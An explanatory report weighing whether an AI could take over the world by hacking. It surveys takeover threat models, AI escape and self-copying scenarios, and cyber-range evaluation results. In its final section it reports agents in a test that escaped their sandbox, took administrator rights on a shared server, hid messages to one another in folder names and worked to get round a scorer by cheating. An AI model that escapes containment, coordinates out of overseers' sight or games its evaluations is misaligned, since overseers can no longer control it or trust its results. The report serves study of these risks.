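# Could an AI take over the world by hacking?

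## What hacking is and what taking over the world would mean

Hacking means gaining access to or control of a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals do it for money, spies for information, and armies for an advantage in war. AI systems can now do some of it, and researchers have asked for years whether a system that was good enough at it could take power over people, not only machines. The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that work through long tasks with little supervision) belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

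People who discuss the danger make at least three different claims: that an AI could take over the internet, that it could black out a country, and that it could rule the world. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents might seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton expects a large incident this year or next, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026). Evidence for either claim is weak evidence that an AI could govern anyone.

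Writers nonetheless slide from one to the next. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes from the claim in its title to a risk of "civilisational catastrophe" within a few lines. *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian retelling of a Daily Mail feature, tells an hour-by-hour story in which the lights go out, then the money disappears, then nuclear weapons are launched. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, sensibly told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that "the more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally."

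### How an intrusion proceeds

All software contains mistakes. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) estimates that a typical modern application has hundreds if not thousands, and most never cause problems. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can deliberately trigger and benefit from. For example, a web form might run commands that a visitor types into it. An exploit is a method of using the vulnerability, such as a small program that sends those commands to the form. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the defender has no fix for yet, such as one in a phone's messaging app that the app's maker doesn't know about.

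Schneier's example of a complete intrusion is the theft of records from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. He attributes the theft to the Chinese military. In March 2017 the intruders used a vulnerability in the software package Apache Struts to enter a web portal where consumers filed complaints. From there they moved to other parts of the network, where they found usernames and passwords that gave them access to still more of it. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

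In most intrusions, the attacker finds a way in, gains privileges, spreads to other machines and keeps their access, roughly in that order. Privileges are what an account is allowed to do on a machine. For example, a visitor to a complaints portal can fill in a form, while an administrator can read every file and install programs. An intruder who starts with a visitor's privileges therefore looks for a flaw or a stored password that gives them an administrator's.

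Hackers can break in without exploiting a software flaw. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer prompted by Amodei's warning, says that early versions of the malicious program Mirai captured large numbers of cameras and routers by trying just 64 combinations of common factory-set usernames and passwords. Another route is social engineering, which means tricking a person into helping. For example, someone in a finance department might get an email that seems to come from the chief executive and asks for a wire transfer.

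The part of hacking that matters most for a takeover is what security specialists call persistence, which means keeping access to a machine after its owner restarts, repairs or searches it. An intruder might, for instance, create a second, hidden administrator account that still works when the owner closes the first. Equifax's intruders kept their access for four months, largely because nobody had noticed them. Keeping access is much harder when the owner knows about the intrusion and is looking for it, and an attacker who wanted to control the world would have to do it against nearly every owner at once.

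A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Sabin describes one that researchers at the security firm Calif built with help from AI models. It could hijack an account on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victim's contacts without their having to click on anything. A botnet is a network of compromised machines that someone controls remotely. DoNews reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department acted with German and Canadian authorities against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators rented the devices out to other criminals, who used them in hundreds of thousands of attacks.

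Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, such as the controller that opens and closes valves in a waterworks. These computers are often separate from the ones in the office, so an attacker who scrambles a water company's billing records can hurt the company without interrupting the water supply.

### Five levels of outcome

In this report, taking over the world means gaining lasting, irreversible control over humanity's collective decisions. Controlling or breaking machines is not enough to meet this definition, and neither is controlling the decisions of one company or country. A week of chaos would not count either, however bad it was, if people then recovered.

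Short of that there are several things an attacker can achieve, and they call for different evidence.

| Level | What the attacker has achieved | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaking in | Access to a system without permission | The Equifax intrusion | The owner closes the way in |
| 2. Holding many machines | Command of a great many computers over time | The botnets of March 2026 | Owners and police clean the machines or cut them off |
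| 3. Large-scale damage | Disruption or loss across a region, an industry or a country | A week without working banks | Repair |
| 4. Coercion | People decide differently because of what the attacker does or threatens | A government drops a law to keep the power on | The victims refuse, or the threat loses its force |
| 5. Lasting rule | Control of collective decisions that people cannot take back | None so far | By definition, nothing people can do |

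The levels measure control over people, not how terrible the outcome is. An attack that killed millions and left nobody in charge would count as large-scale damage. It would be a catastrophe, and many people who warn about AI have catastrophe in mind rather than rule by machines, but the two need separate arguments.

Damage is also a poor sign that anyone has control. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). No attacker was involved. When failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he said he was 98 per cent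 sure that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

Placed on this scale, several of the best-known warnings turn out to be more modest than their headlines. Amodei's concerns the holding of machines, and he puts the harm at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is damage. Hinton has compared the incident he expects to Chernobyl, but according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* he means a massive power failure or a financial system that stops for a week, and he added that we could recover from it. He even hopes that it would make people pay attention. UNIAN's *"На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль": хрещений батько ШІ попередив про майбутню катастрофу* relays an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves preparing for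 a first AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack on banks, the internet, power or water, after which governments would clamp down on the technology. A forecast like that takes for granted that governments are still there afterwards and still able to pass laws. (Hinton and Amodei both have graver fears about AI in the longer run. Those rest on more than blackouts.)

Some authors think of the outcomes as rungs on a ladder. Ivezic (2026) writes in *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* that the intrusions of July 2026 "climbed the first rung". The image is useful as long as readers don't assume that each rung is equally hard to reach, or that the skills an attacker needs to reach one are enough to reach the next.

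### A gang, a spy service and a junta

An attacker can skip levels. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a hospital, encrypts its files, and offers to sell the key needed to read them. The gang holds few machines by the standards of a botnet, and although patients may suffer badly, the country as a whole does not. The gang has still reached coercion, because the hospital's managers must now decide whether to pay, which they would not otherwise have considered. But this coercion is narrow. It affects one decision and ends when the hospital pays or restores its files from backups, and the gang never gets to appoint the hospital's director or set its budget.

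Suppose a state secretly breaks into the computers of another state's power grid and controls them, perhaps for years, without disrupting the power supply. It can coerce the other government only if that government knows about the threat, but revealing the access also tells that government where to search. A spy service can accept this risk because its government can still apply pressure with soldiers, diplomats and trade if the access is lost. An AI that relied on hacking alone would have no other means of pressure.

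Unlike a gang or a spy service, a military junta that controls the ministries may never have touched a computer. Yet it rules its country, because officials carry out its orders, taxes come in, and courts pass its sentences. Neither of the others comes close to that. Even a junta's rule may not last, though. Argentina's generals seized power in 1976 with control of the army and the whole state apparatus, and an elected president had replaced them by the end of 1983.

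Unlike a junta, hackers who break into a government's computers don't have people who obey them. Somebody with administrator's rights on every computer in a ministry could forge orders, redirect payments and read all the mail, and for a while clerks and soldiers might act on the forgeries without knowing it. Once they found out, they could refuse to obey. Anyone who argues that an attacker could come to rule by hacking has to explain why that refusal would not matter, or how the attacker would keep them from ever finding out.

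### What "by hacking alone" leaves out

How much an AI could do by hacking alone depends on what "alone" excludes. In the strict sense, the AI uses only unauthorized access to computers, without persuading people, using new weapons or relying on authority that people have given it. In the broad sense, it acts only through networks but can also deceive, pay and persuade people online.

People who agree on what an AI did can still disagree about whether it did it by hacking alone, if one uses the strict sense and the other the broad sense. Imagine a power company that keeps its control-room computers off the internet. An AI cannot reach them, but it breaks into the company's email, learns that one of the engineers is deep in debt, and offers him stolen cryptocurrency to carry a memory stick into the building. He does, and the region loses power. In the strict sense, the AI did not cause the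 blackout by hacking alone, because its break-ins got it only the emails and the money, and it needed the engineer to carry the memory stick inside. In the broad sense it did, because it acted only through a network.

The same ambiguity turns up in the public debate. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay how an AI might escape its developer by running on outside machines. Nobody could switch it off, he said, "because either you're paying for your service" or the people paying don't know it is there. Using someone's servers without their knowledge is hacking in the strict sense, but renting them is commerce, even if the money was stolen. Amodei leans towards the broad reading. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of his, defines powerful AI as having "all the interfaces available to a human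 working virtually", and a human working virtually can hire, flatter and lie to people.

Both senses have drawbacks. The strict sense is narrower than what security professionals mean by an attack, because real intruders routinely fool people, so showing that strict hacking falls short would be limited comfort. The broad sense is closer to how an AI would behave if it wanted power, but it counts the effects of money and persuasion as hacking. Authority that people grant an AI is different from hacking in either sense. The Daily Mail's apocalypse scenario begins with an AI locking staff out of a data centre that its owners had already put it in charge of, so its first step involves little breaking in.

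### Schneier's wider sense of hacking

Schneier applies the word "hack" to any system of rules, not just computers. One of his definitions is "something that a system allows, but that is unintended and unanticipated by its designers". His favourite example is the tax code. Companies such as Google and Apple have shifted profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries using an arrangement nicknamed the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which exploits the way several countries' laws interact. He cites estimates that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. He also describes hacks of markets and of legislatures, such as the filibuster, which he traces to ancient Rome, and the gerrymander.

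His distinction between a bug and a vulnerability also applies to tax law. A typo in the American tax law of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, which left bereaved families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. The typo was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

Schneier expected AI to find thousands of loopholes, either because someone feeds it the world's tax codes and asks for profitable tricks, or because it finds one while pursuing some other goal. He was writing in 2021 about specialised systems, thought general AI was probably decades away, and noted that human hackers would control the AI ones. He was concerned with how institutions could be bent, mostly by people who could afford the tools. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, a shorter version for Wired, Schneier (2021) observed that an AI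 can only start on such a problem once someone has put all the rules into a form a computer can process, so the vagueness of most human arrangements protects them for now.

If hacking has this wider meaning, the question of world takeover becomes too easy. People have always bent rules to gain power, and an AI that did so would be practising politics or law. Under the ordinary, narrow meaning, it remains an open question what unauthorized access to computers would add. Still, Schneier's comparison shows a difference in how quickly defenders can undo each kind of hack. Software makers can often release a fix soon after they learn of a flaw. Congress took about two years, until December 2019, to repeal the provision that had taxed bereaved military families, although everyone agreed it was a mistake. In the Wired article, Schneier worries about legislative hacks so entrenched that politics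 prevents their repair.

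## The argument that hacking could be enough

To show that an AI could come to rule by hacking alone, in the strict sense, someone would have to defend at least five premises:

- P1: The AI can break into almost any networked system faster than defenders can shut it out.
- P2: It can keep what it takes, including compute, meaning the processors and memory it runs on.
- P3: Through those systems it can cause decisive physical effects, such as a blackout across a continent.
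- P4: Those effects, or the threat of them, make people yield.
- P5: It can sustain itself without willing human labour.

If all five hold, the AI rules the world, provided that people keep giving in to its demands. P4 therefore has to cover every later demand as well as the first, including ones that people would hate far more than a month without electricity.

P5 is on the list because computers wear out. Power stations need fuel, cooling systems need repairs, and replacement chips come from factories where people work. "Willing" includes people who work out of fear, so an AI that satisfied P4 might order technicians to look after its data centres. That arrangement would be precarious, because the AI would need working computers to threaten the technicians who kept those computers running.

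P3 can also interfere with P2. Suppose an AI controls a country's power grid and threatens to shut it down. If its own data centres draw on the same grid, carrying out the threat would leave them on backup generators, which need people to deliver fuel. The AI could run on computers in a neighbouring country instead, but then it would need another way to threaten that country.

The argument is easier to make for hacking in the broad sense, because the AI can then hire electricians and bribe people for access to control rooms. It still needs people willing to do the work, but it can get them if enough people take the money and either don't find out or don't care who is paying.

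Whether an AI would ever try to take power is a separate dispute. The five premises concern only what would happen if it did.

### Hacking in the best-known takeover scenarios

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking among six "superpowers", skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The other five are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, the AI in Bostrom's account could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control.

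Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a hacking superpower would satisfy P1 more or less by definition, since all the world's defenders together couldn't match it, and it would probably satisfy P2 as well. The other premises don't follow. For example, hacking skill doesn't help with a valve that someone has to turn by hand. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, escapes if it has to, and then acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset. It would get its military force from technology research and its supporters from social manipulation.

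Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also treats hacking as a means to other things. He lists it among eleven ways an AI might gain power, alongside secrecy, money, human labour, social influence and destructive capacity. Being able to hack easily would help an AI acquire compute, steal money and information, and take over automated infrastructure. He gives P2 some support, because he thinks an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be quite difficult to eradicate. On P3 and P5, he argues that automated infrastructure is easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs people, and that much more of the world may be automated by the time such AIs exist. Timing also matters for P1, because he says the AI should be judged against the defences that exist in its own day.

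Holden Karnofsky makes a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AIs that are no cleverer than skilled people, but exist in enormous numbers. On his figures, training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. He asks readers to imagine that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

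Karnofsky's scenario fits the broad sense of hacking alone, and human helpers are important to it. His AIs might find security holes in the servers they already run on and pretend to do their owner's work. But humans could still attack or shut down the sites that hold most of the servers, so the AIs would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where servers and factories are safe. Human allies would buy or rent it for them. These allies might be dupes, blackmail victims or people promised good treatment later. The AIs could then build robots and weapons there until people hesitated to attack it, much as they do with many small countries today.

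Hacking reappears at the end of Karnofsky's story as one of several ways the AIs could win. They might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, use bioweapons, or infiltrate the world's computers so thoroughly that they could "disable or control most others' equipment". That last option satisfies P3 by hacking. But the AIs would still have needed people to get their headquarters. Karnofsky also considers a world with very few AIs, where a single one starts by hacking into enough servers to make some copies of itself, then recruits a few allies and begins earning money to rent more servers.

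*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines three steps that a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside its operators' control, could take. First, it plans and gathers resources and skills. Second, it gains influence in society by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking. Third, it disempowers humanity, for example with engineered bioweapons.

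They are also the most explicit about P5, and they reject it for the near term. They write that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. It would have to persuade people to do what it wanted, and in a government or company with a strict hierarchy it might need to persuade only the leader. Hacking could supply material for blackmail or money for a bribe. They also warn against taking comfort from an AI's confinement to the internet, since the leader of an organisation could do all their work remotely today. That is true, but such a leader already has people who follow their orders, which a hacker does not.

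Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make hacking an early step too. In their story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a company's model escapes and spreads through computer networks, but it works through people for a long time, and an engineered biological virus does the decisive damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss hacking largely as something states might do to sabotage a rival's AI project.

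An AI might not need to break out, because people might release it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists reasons they might do so: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, for instance because they are close to death. Bengio and his co-authors cite Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) for the possibility that people who would welcome AI replacing humanity might deliberately give it a goal of self-preservation. Sotala adds that an AI could be in charge while officially only advising a company, if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In cases like these the AI gets past P1 and P2 without hacking, so they are reasons to worry about AI in general rather than about its hacking skill.

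### The closest anyone comes to the strict version

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published in 2023, contains two stories in which an imagined future system with superhuman hacking skills relies heavily on hacking. In one, a user tells the system to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Collecting information becomes its overriding drive, and it breaks into other people's computers to run thousands of copies of itself and collect faster. Since people will eventually notice and try to shut it down, it first disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems.

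The scenario so far is strict hacking and covers the first three premises. Steinhardt then adds mass persuasion, human confederates, and drones that carry explosives and assassinate world leaders. Even then, he concludes that the scenario "doesn't obviously lead to a defeat for humanity", although he wouldn't call humanity's survival a safe bet.

The other story involves no weapons or persuasion. A government sends an AI to attack one target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The AI makes smaller versions of itself to fit the machines it captures, and some of them lose the restriction to the original target. These copy themselves indiscriminately, which helps them spread faster than the rest, and soon they occupy a large fraction of the world's computers and phones. They keep inventing new ways to break in, so they also capture every device that people rebuild, and people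 are permanently locked out of everything digital.

Of the catastrophes in the literature covered here, this one relies most purely on hacking, but it is not a takeover, because nobody gives or obeys orders. On the scale of outcomes it is large-scale damage, however long it lasts. P5 is also a problem for it, because the copies run on machines that people make, connect and supply with electricity. People who could no longer use those machines would have little reason to build new ones or leave the old ones plugged in.

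For each of his four stories (the other two concern cutthroat business competition and a bioweapon), Steinhardt estimated a 3 to 20 per cent chance that something like it is possible. For it to actually happen, a capable enough system would also have to try it and succeed. He ranked the runaway cyberattack as one of the two most plausible stories. But he found some of the scenarios, including hacking, harder to make work than he had expected, which moderately lowered his estimate of the overall danger.

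*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also describes a threat of damage rather than takeover, as its title indicates, so it doesn't supply a strict version of the argument, in which hacking alone would be enough. According to the paper, existing research on catastrophe from military AI covers its use in platforms for strategic weapons, such as nuclear command or bioweapons, while nuclear-armed states have signalled that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. An AI that attacked infrastructure through networks would bypass that safeguard.

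None of these authors argues that an AI could take over the world by hacking alone, in the strict sense of the word. They use hacking to explain how an AI escapes, acquires computers and money, or weakens its opponents. In their accounts, the rest of the takeover depends on persuasion, weapons, robots or hired help, so an argument against the strict claim doesn't count against their views.

### Multiplying the premises

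Even if each of the five premises is fairly likely, the chance that all of them hold could be small. How small depends on how much the truth of one premise changes the likelihood of the others. People have argued about this for years in debates over AI takeover.

Carlsmith provides the best-known calculation. His conclusion is that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He gives his six premises these probabilities, each on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

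| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan strategically and outdo the best people at things that bring power becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
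| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He never claimed the estimate was very precise. The total ranged from about 1 per cent with low guesses for every premise to about 40 per cent with high ones.

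Most of these premises concern whether people will build dangerous systems, so the total is only weak evidence about hacking. The fifth premise is more relevant because it covers the step from damage on a huge scale to permanent loss of control. Carlsmith, who was considering all eleven mechanisms, thought this step slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. An AI limited to one of them could hardly do better in the same circumstances.

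The chance that all five premises are true depends on how they are connected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of P1 to P5 has a 63.5 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that they are independent, so learning that one is true doesn't change the chance that the others are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.635⁵, or about 10 per cent.

Now suppose that the premises have a common cause, which is the AI having a very large lead in capability over everyone who might stop it. Suppose also that the chance of such a lead is 30 per cent, and that each premise has a 95 per cent chance of being true with the lead and a 50 per cent chance without it. The average for each premise is the same as before, because 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635. But the chance that all five are true is now 0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5⁵, which is about 25 per cent.

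| Premise (all figures invented) | With a large lead | Without one | On average | If all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| P2 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% | 70% |
| P3 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% | 77% |
| P4 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% | 84% |
| P5 | 95% | 50% | 63.5% | 88% |
| Product of the column | 77% | 3% | 10% | 25% |

The probabilities in the last column rise because each success is evidence that the AI has a large lead. An AI that has broken into nearly everything is therefore more likely to keep what it has taken. Multiplying the figures in that column gives the right answer, 25 per cent, because each figure takes the earlier premises into account, whereas multiplying the averages is misleading.

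People find this hard to do, as Carlsmith acknowledges of his own method. Forecasters struggle to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they tend to treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give an argument with five premises at most a 59 per cent chance, and one with ten premises at most 35 per cent, even if every premise is obvious. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

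A conclusion can also be true when one of the premises is false. P3 requires physical effects, but an AI that had read the private messages of every politician in a country might coerce many of them without causing any physical effects. The five-premise total leaves out that route, so it is too low.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide the same problem. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that an early superintelligence has the means to control anything on Earth, including people. Someone assigning a single probability to that premise would probably not consider details such as fuel deliveries. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version of his own argument and again got about 5 per cent, but he gave the agreement little weight because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

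The connections can also work in the opposite direction. If the blackouts that would make people yield also cut power to the AI's own computers, then P4 becomes more likely in just those cases where P2 becomes less likely. With five premises at 63.5 per cent each, the chance that all are true can be anything from zero to 63.5 per cent, depending on how they are connected. An overall estimate that doesn't explain these connections therefore leaves out the most important part of the calculation.

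### What a large lead would settle

Critics of takeover scenarios tend to stress the chain of five premises because each seems to them to require a different skill. The AI would have to break into computers, stay hidden, wreck turbines, extort governments and run an industrial economy. Each task has its own obstacles, and an attacker who excels at one may be hopeless at another.

Proponents tend to stress the common cause because they are thinking of a system that is better than people at all of these jobs for the same reason. Bostrom's AI may well develop all six superpowers once it starts improving itself. If such a system exists, assessing each premise separately is a bit like asking whether a grandmaster will beat a beginner in the opening, then in the middlegame, then in the endgame. In the invented example, more than nine-tenths of the 25 per cent comes from the cases with a large lead,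 so two people who disagreed only about the chance of such a lead would reach very different estimates.

They might also disagree about whether a lead would make every premise more likely. Suppose that P5 had only a 10 per cent chance with or without one, because the robots that could replace human workers didn't exist yet. The total would fall from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent. However strong the common cause is, the argument can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely premise. The dependence on human industry that Bengio and colleagues describe therefore seriously weakens the strict version. A proponent can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would design the robots or talk people into building them. But people would still have to build the first ones, and persuading them to do so isn't hacking.

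Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubts that greater intelligence necessarily brings much greater power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans a spectacular increase in power over other animals. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis points out that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. Davis's objection shows that we can't infer a system's power from its intelligence, but not that a more intelligent system would be harmless.

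Bengio and colleagues defend the inference with an analogy from chess. We can't predict which moves a chess program will use to beat us, but we know that it will win, and they think it is just as futile to try to predict how a hostile superintelligence would escape our control. They are right that a route may exist even if we can't think of one. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent. With only a king against a king and queen, it cannot win, and a competent amateur will beat it. P3, P4 and P5 concern whether an AI that can act only through computers starts with enough resources to win, which can't be settled by its skill alone.

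An attacker's lead also depends on how capable the defenders are. Carlsmith expects a world with such systems to have much better ways of detecting and stopping them, some of which would use AI. If defenders have systems nearly as good as the attacker's, a lead becomes less likely, and so all five premises become less likely to hold. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power helps only if the defenders' AIs stay on our side. He thinks we would be in trouble if AIs in general had goals different from ours and were willing to coordinate. In his view, having many capable AIs in the world is not reassuring in itself, because many of them could side with the attacker.

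Another reply to the critics is that there are many possible routes to catastrophe. Sotala concedes that the critics are right about any single scenario, since it has "lots of burdensome details" and each of them can fail, but he answers that catastrophe could come by route A or B or C. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because a few crucial capabilities might be enough for disaster. Having more routes does raise the total risk. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. However, only routes that consist of hacking are relevant to whether hacking could be enough. The possibility of a bioweapon, a bribed general or a trusted adviser that nobody dares to overrule makes catastrophe more likely, but not catastrophe by hacking alone.

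Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success. Ten independent attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders learn from the ones that fail. Carlsmith expects frightening failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, any of which would make the next attempt harder. But he also expects more capable systems to be better at foreseeing which attempts people would detect, and so to make fewer of the clumsy attempts that people could learn from.

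## How well AI systems hack, and whether defenders keep up

P1 is the premise that an AI can break into almost any networked system faster than defenders can shut it out. A proper test would need a capable AI, a well-defended target, and people trying to stop the attack. The best-known tests leave out the human defenders, but an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 came closer to meeting these conditions.

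### A simulated company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model starts with access to part of the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

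Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that includes industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

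These results probably understate what the models can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the scores were still rising when the models reached the limit.

But the range is also easier than a real network. It has no active defenders, lacks the defensive software that companies often install, and doesn't penalize a model for doing things that would set off an alarm. For example, the model can probe every machine it can reach. In a real company, a security team might notice the probing and disconnect the machine it came from before the model got to the later steps. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

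### How quickly the scores are rising

AISI also measures how long a hacking task can be before a model becomes unreliable at it. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of shorter tasks. For over a third of them, it bases the estimate on timing experts. It then works out the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

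In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the newer rate, the length would multiply by almost 6 in a year, rather than by about 2.8.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to get from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour ones. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and a version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested the following spring completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. (The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacker of its day.)

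AISI doesn't know whether the two models are the start of a faster trend. Its longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, isn't hard enough to show where the newest models begin to fail. It also has only six long tasks, and experts have timed themselves on few of them. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

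OpenAI has since rated a later model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. That criterion is close to P1's claim about breaking in, but it doesn't cover how quickly defenders could respond. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it.

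### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. Each AI agent gets a target program that protects a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent has broken in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server running a program called Artifactory.

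The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI let some agents work for days, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings for another way to succeed.

OpenAI had already received several warnings. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving one another notes on the Artifactory server, and some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They repaired the server, reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker,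 and let the tests resume on 7 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Its three authors are outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders on the server and use their names as messages. It used them to ask for help. Other agents found the message and replied, and within a few hours more than 50 of them were using the folders as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

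The agents soon worked out how to cheat by calculating the flag for any task. They held back because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method. Most of the hacking that followed was an attempt to get around this check, but OpenAI had never set it up, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

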